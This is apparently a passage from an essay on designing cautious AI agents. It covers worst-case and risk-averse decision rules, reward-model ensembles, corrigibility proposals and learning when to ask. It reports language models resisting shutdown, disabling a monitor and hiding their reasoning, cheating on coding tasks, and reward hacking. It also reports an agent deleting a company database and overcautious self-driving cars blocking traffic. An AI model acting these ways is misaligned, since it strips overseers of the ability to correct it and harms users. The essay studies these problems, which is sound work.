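| What does waiting lose? | Seconds if the user is present, a night's work if she is asleep | Too much in an emergency, less once the car has stopped safely | Little if the target is fixed, perhaps the whole opportunity if it moves |
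| Can people undo a mistake? | Usually, if backups work, but not the release of private data | A wrong turn, but not a serious collision | No, if people have died |

A car traveling at 50 kilometers per hour covers about 70 meters in the five seconds a remote operator might need to answer. If a child runs into the road, the car has to brake without waiting for the operator. There is little value uncertainty to resolve, because nearly everyone agrees that the car should avoid the child. Passengers can usually state their preferences before the trip.

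A stopped car can ask for help with little risk of hitting anyone. But stopping keeps options open only where the car isn't in the way, and Waymo's stopped cars blocked traffic during the San Francisco power outage. A designer therefore can't treat stopping and asking for help as a safe default everywhere.

In military targeting, a mistake can be fatal and permanent, which is a strong reason to wait when the target will still be there. Suppose a correct strike on a building is worth 1, a mistaken one is worth −10, and there is a 5% chance that the building contains only civilians. Striking now has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. Waiting for conclusive information is worth 0.95 if the target cannot disappear, and it remains the better choice unless the chance of losing the target exceeds about 53%. Over a day, that chance may be close to zero for a building, but it could easily exceed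 the threshold for a vehicle about to leave.

Waiting for an officer's approval is less useful if she has no independent information. If she sees only the evidence the system selected, she may approve a strike based on an outdated map, however carefully she reviews that evidence. If she has to review 100 proposals in an eight-hour shift, she also has less than five minutes for each.

The officer's answer may also leave out some of the values at stake. In the off-switch game, only the human's interests matter, but here much of the possible harm falls on civilians whom nobody has asked. Even a perfectly rational officer would give the system reliable information only about her own objectives, which may not give enough weight to the civilians' interests.

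## What makes an agent cautious if uncertainty does not?

When a person's answer carries little information or would arrive too late, an agent that maximizes expected value will act without it. To make the agent careful in these cases, designers have to change something other than its uncertainty. They can give bad outcomes extra weight, build deference into the agent's preferences, train it to ask, or give it written instructions to be careful.

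### Risk-averse and worst-case rules

One risk-averse rule subtracts a penalty for how widely an option's value varies. With the original scores for the lake, dredging is worth 5 on average with a standard deviation of 10, while clearing weeds by hand is certain to be worth 2. If the penalty is more than 0.3 per unit of standard deviation, the machine clears the weeds by hand, giving up 3 points of expected value to avoid the gamble.

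The penalty also counts against good surprises. Suppose another option has a nine-in-ten chance of being worth 2 and a one-in-ten chance of being worth 100, depending on which objective is correct. Its mean is 11.8 and its standard deviation is 29.4. With a penalty of 0.4 per unit of standard deviation, it scores about 0.04, so the machine chooses clearing by hand instead, even though the other option could never turn out worse.

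An agent using a worst-case rule ignores the probabilities of its candidate objectives. It finds each option's lowest score under any candidate and picks the option whose lowest score is highest. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) uses this rule to protect a robot from its designer's oversights. The designer writes a reward function for crossing a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target, but forgets that lava exists. The robot treats this reward function as evidence of what she wants, not as a complete statement of it. Because there was no lava in training, any score for lava would have led to the same behavior there. The robot's candidates therefore include some reward functions that make lava terrible and others that make it harmless.

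The mean-reward lemma implies that averaging these candidates would discard the uncertainty, so the robot takes the path with the best worst case. In tests with 5% lava, it entered the lava less often than a robot that took the designer's reward literally, even when it had no lava sensor and worked from raw measurements. The method did less well when the robot first had to classify each patch of ground as one of the terrain types the designer knew about.

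This is good evidence that a decision rule can make an uncertain agent cautious where averaging would not, although the tests used only small grids and simple reward functions. According to the paper, the robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as "a giant pot of gold".

### How a worst-case rule stalls

Suppose the lake machine has a fourth candidate objective, with a probability of one in a thousand, that values the reeds growing among the weeds. The scores compare each option with leaving the lake alone:

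| | Swimming | Boating | Wildlife | Reeds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dredge the lake | 10 | 10 | −15 | −20 | −20 |
| Clear weeds by hand | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave the lake alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the reeds objective makes the machine do nothing instead of clearing the weeds by hand, although clearing is still worth almost 2 on average. Such an improbable objective would have little effect on a plain average unless its stakes were very high, but under a worst-case rule it can block any act that is even slightly bad by its standard. The more objectives the designer lists, the more likely it is that every useful act is bad under at least one of them.

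Doing nothing wins here only because the designer gave it a score of 0 under every objective. If she compared each option with dredging instead, dredging would score 0 throughout. Clearing by hand would score −8 for swimming and boating, and doing nothing would score −10. The worst-case rule would then favor dredging, although each objective still ranks the options as before. The change would not affect a ranking by plain average.

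The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* describes this problem and compares three reference points. If the robot's starting position counts as zero, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. In the tests, the best reference point was what the robot would typically have encountered in training, probably because the test areas resembled the training area.

An agent can limit stalling by ignoring the least likely candidates. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers several models of how the world works and produces reward. It selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models.

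In the lake example, a β of 0.75 covers only swimming and boating, so the machine dredges. A β of 0.95 also covers wildlife, so the machine clears the weeds by hand. A β of 0.9995 covers the reeds too, so the machine does nothing. The designer therefore decides how cautious the machine is by choosing β, and the right choice depends on which objectives are on the list.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event that has not happened before. This covers any event up to a chosen level of complexity, including disasters that the designers could not describe. The guarantee is much stronger than any that averaging can offer, but it also applies to good events, so the agent would be just as unlikely to cause an unprecedented success.

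The exact calculation is also intractable, and Cohen and Hutter can only hope that practical approximations will behave similarly. They report that Gaskett tested a simpler and more extreme form of pessimism in 2003 and found that it did more harm than good.

### Groups of reward models

Developers of language models face a related problem in training. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. One defense is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score.

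| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, which fools two models | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Answer B, which is decent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Answer C, which fools all three | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Between A and B, ranking by average score favors A and ranking by worst score favors B. Neither rule helps against C, which might exploit a bias toward long answers that all three models share.

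Coste and others tested a worst-case rule and a penalty for disagreement between the models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reviews this line of research and concludes that, without extra information about unfamiliar answers, groups of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to a method that trains on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The resulting method estimates each answer's reward several times and uses the lowest estimate.

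Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze why shared mistakes are so persistent. Suppose that J models make errors with the same variance σ², and that the average correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If ρ is 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and a hundred reduce it only to 0.505σ², slightly less of a reduction than two independent models would give. Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone, because the models' scores agree whether they are all right or all wrong in the same way. Finding the error requires an outside check on quality.

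A list of candidate objectives has the same weakness if one designer wrote it or the agent learned every candidate from the same data. A worst-case rule protects something only if at least one candidate assigns it value. In the lava tests, the robot was safe because some of its candidate reward functions penalized lava, even though the designer had never thought of lava.

Caution in one stage of training may also cause problems later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative training on a fixed set of data amplifies reward hacking when the model later learns from new interactions. In its formula, stronger conservatism causes more of this damage, so the best setting balances the damage against the quality of the original training. One suggested mechanism is that the model quickly finds answers that fool some but not all of a group of reward models, which averaging their scores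 does not prevent.

### Why a risk-averse agent may ask less

Risk aversion can make an agent consult less, even when asking is free. Good's theorem, that free information never hurts, applies to agents that maximize expected utility. Neth points out that agents that give special weight to bad outcomes can prefer not to know, because they also give special weight to the chance that the evidence will mislead them. He draws on the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility.

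In Buchak's theory, an option is worth its worst outcome plus each possible improvement multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on the probability p of doing at least that well. An expected-value maximizer uses p itself as the weight. A risk-averse agent might use p² instead, so a coin toss for an extra 100 adds 25 rather than 50.

In the simplified hotel example, a room is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40 to Alice. For the risk-averse assistant, booking without asking is worth −40 + 0.25 × 100 = −15, so it would rather not book. Now suppose that it can ask Alice, but that her answer misleads it 25% of the time. There is a 12.5% chance that it books a room she dislikes, a 50% chance that it books nothing, and a 37.5% chance that it books a room she likes. Asking is worth

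−40 + 0.875² × 40 + 0.375² × 60 ≈ −0.9.

The assistant therefore books nothing and doesn't ask. An expected-value maximizer would value asking at 17.5 and booking outright at 10, so it would ask. The risk-averse assistant asks only if Alice's answers mislead it less than about 23% of the time, compared with 40% for the expected-value maximizer.

If the assistant asked and heard a yes, it would trust the answer, and booking would then be worth −40 + 0.75² × 100, or about 16. It still avoids asking because it gives more weight to the chance of being misled before it asks than it would afterwards.

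Here the assistant does little harm by doing nothing, since Alice only misses a room she might have liked. But if doing nothing led to the worst outcome, a risk-averse agent could act without asking, to avoid a mistaken refusal.

### Preferences that put deference first

Designers can also reward deference directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes five separate goals for a corrigible agent, meaning one willing to accept correction and shutdown. In order of priority, the agent should wait for the human's decision, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, limit its impact, and do its task well. It maximizes a weighted sum of these goals, with weights far enough apart that a lower goal cannot outweigh a higher one.

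In a version with only two goals, the agent gets +w for waiting and −w for acting without approval, and the task is always worth between −B and B. Compared with waiting, acting without approval loses 2w and can gain at most 2B. If w is greater than B, the agent therefore always waits, regardless of its confidence or the human's error rate. The agent in Garber and colleagues' file example would then wait with both kinds of code.

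This agent still maximizes expected value. It defers because its designers assigned deference a higher value than any result of the task could have. If they underestimated how valuable the task could be, deference would no longer be guaranteed.

The main drawback is that the agent waits for approval before every action, even trivial ones. Nayebi also proves that deferring to people and benefiting them are independent, so neither guarantees the other. His guarantee of benefit assumes an overseer who stops every action that looks worse than shutdown given what she knows. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so an agent that always waited for approval from people like them would still carry out most of the dangerous commands it proposed. Developers would also have to measure truthfulness and impact over long tasks, which Nayebi lists as an unsolved problem.

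In their paper on incomplete preferences, Benavoli and colleagues first show that an agent cannot be both useful and easy to shut down if the value of shutting down is a fixed amount added to the value of its task. The value of shutting down has to depend on the instruction, so that stopping is better than continuing when the human says "shut down" and worse when she doesn't. They then give obeying the instruction absolute priority over any benefit from the task.

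Such preferences are "non-Archimedean", meaning no amount of the lesser good can add up to the greater one. For the reasons given earlier, the agent must also have value uncertainty and allow for options that people cannot compare.

An agent that gives absolute priority to obeying shutdown orders would abandon any task to reduce its chance of missing one from two in a million to one in a million. Large finite weights avoid this problem, which is the fanaticism that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes for absolute bans on killing. Benavoli and colleagues also concede that preferences that depend on the instruction are hard to learn from examples.

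### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes leaving gaps in an agent's preferences. The agent would have preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. It would have no preference between a short run and a long one, so it would not sacrifice anything to delay a shutdown.

Thorstad describes how Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents to behave like this in small grids. The agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. They learned to choose almost randomly between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose.

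Thorstad objects that this can make agents much less useful. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game offers ten. An agent that always chooses the long game collects ten coins, but one that chooses at random averages 5.5. If the long game offered 100 coins, the random agent would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness does not count this loss, because it compares agents only with others that run for the same time.

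### Goals that accept being changed

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to avoid such losses by rewriting an agent's goal. Suppose a robot will probably receive a shutdown signal on its way to a target. It can go straight there or first press a button that disables the signal. It can also accept or refuse any signal it receives. Its original goal might give these values:

| | Refuses signals | Accepts signals |
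|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the target | 10 | 5 |
| Disables the signal first | 9 | 9 |

The robot will go straight to the target and refuse to shut down. If its designers forbid it to refuse, it will disable the shutdown signal first, because 9 is more than 5. If they reward it for shutting down, it may try to trigger the signal.

Hudson's method scores each route as though the robot would refuse all signals, then adds a small bonus for accepting them. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight to the target and accepting signals scores 10.1, the highest of the four options. The robot receives this reward when it chooses, before it moves, so a later shutdown does not reduce it. Hudson proves that the rewritten goal loses no performance if nobody sends a signal, and that no other goal that accepts correction does better.

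The method also worked when Hudson simply described the rewritten goal to three language models. They had coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. Models that knew they could disable the monitor did so 73% of the time. The rewritten goal reduced this to 1%, and reduced attempts to hide their reasoning from 17% to 0.1%.

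The models with the rewritten goal still cheated 92% of the time. They accepted correction but were no more careful before anyone corrected them. Hudson acknowledges that an agent can do serious damage before people step in. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took about nine seconds, so being willing to accept a shutdown would not have helped.

### Learning when to ask

Training can teach an agent to ask for supervision without giving it a new theory of value. In one test for *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati trained an agent and its overseer on a grid with lava. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and supervising. If we ignore later effects, asking for supervision is worthwhile when it removes a risk of more than 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

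The overseer in this test did not know the way to the goal, and when it stepped in, it only picked a random move that avoided the lava. The agent and the overseer still learned to reach the goal safely, with the agent asking on about 28% of steps. In tests with tools such as email and smart locks, a trained language model asked on 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones.

The agent asked selectively, as it should if it weighs the value of information, and the results differed greatly between risky and safe steps. But a second language model played the human and learned to supervise at almost every risky step, so the result doesn't show how the agent would behave with people who tire, make mistakes or fail to reply. The designers also had to specify which actions were unsafe or how much harm they might do, so the agent did not have to work out what people wanted to avoid.

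The agent learned partly from its mistakes. Early in training, about 15% of its steps in the grid were unsafe. That rate is acceptable in a simulation but not on a live database.

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that can learn in environments where some errors are irreparable. Before each step, it picks a possible world and a possible mentor at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks they are. If that mentor would do sufficiently better in that world than the agent's worst-case estimate of its own performance, the agent lets the real mentor act. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it deferring to the mentor falls to zero. Unlike Mentee, the agent in Cohen's earlier work with Catt and Hutter, it relies on its own pessimism for safety, while the mentor ensures that it becomes competent.

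Pessimism leads this agent to ask more, whereas risk aversion led Alice's assistant to ask less. The effects differ because Cohen and Hutter added a separate rule for asking. Their agent asks because of that rule, not because asking has the best worst case.

Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2019 result by Kosoy that bounds how much reward an agent can lose while learning in a world with irreversible mistakes. The result assumes an expert mentor and a finite list of possible worlds that includes the real one. Cohen and Hutter allow an infinite list, but it must still include the real world. These algorithms do not stop a designer from leaving out something important.

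### Telling an agent to be careful

Designers can also write caution into an agent's instructions. An agent can follow a rule such as "ask before deleting anything" without estimating how much the answer is worth, so the rule can work even if the agent is overconfident about what people want.

The wording of instructions can greatly affect whether a model resists shutdown. In Thorstad's account of an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when they weren't instructed to allow shutdown. Asking them to allow it reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that this request took priority over any other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions also explained how to comply.

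Where an instruction appears can matter too. Developers usually put their standing rules in a system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over the user's messages. Benavoli and colleagues report that most models in the same experiment resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user. These models are now old and the experiment used a single kind of task, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

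A clear rule can still fail if the agent doesn't recognize that it applies. PocketOS had such a rule, but its agent apparently believed it was deleting only test data.

A rule can also leave the hardest judgment to the agent. Suppose the machine in the lake example is told to accept a somewhat worse average result in return for less risk, but not how much worse. Its choice between dredging and clearing the weeds by hand changes when the penalty for each unit of standard deviation passes 0.3. Since the instruction doesn't set this penalty, it allows either choice.

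### When caution does harm

A cautious agent can harm people by delaying or refusing to act, as Waymo's cars did when they stopped to ask for confirmation during the power outage. A worst-case rule can also lead to drastic action. In the earlier mussel example, treating the lake has a value of −4, and leaving it untreated has a value of −12 if the town cares about the native fish and 0 if it doesn't. A worst-case machine treats the lake even if there is only a 1% chance that the town cares, because −4 is better than −12. An expected-value maximizer treats it only if that chance is above one third.

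Thorstad doubts that protection against shutdown resistance justifies a high "safety tax", meaning the usefulness that developers give up for safety. He argues that there is little evidence for catastrophic resistance. The tasks in the shutdown experiment could not have caused serious harm, and once the instructions asked the models to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4.

Whether a safeguard is worth the usefulness it gives up depends on how likely the disaster is. In an earlier example, a robot's plan had a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 and was otherwise worth 45. The expected loss is 10, so a safeguard that prevents it is worthwhile even if it gives up 22% of the plan's benefit. If the chance of disaster were one in 100,000, the limit would be about 0.2%. So people whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a hundred will also differ by about that factor on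 how much usefulness to give up.

Thorstad's objection is strong against agents that choose randomly between short and long runs, because they lose value whenever running longer would be useful. It is much weaker against Hudson's rewritten goals, since an agent with those goals in theory loses nothing unless someone asks for a change. It also has little force against asking before the few irreversible actions, since in the earlier example with 1,000 actions those questions saved more time than they took.
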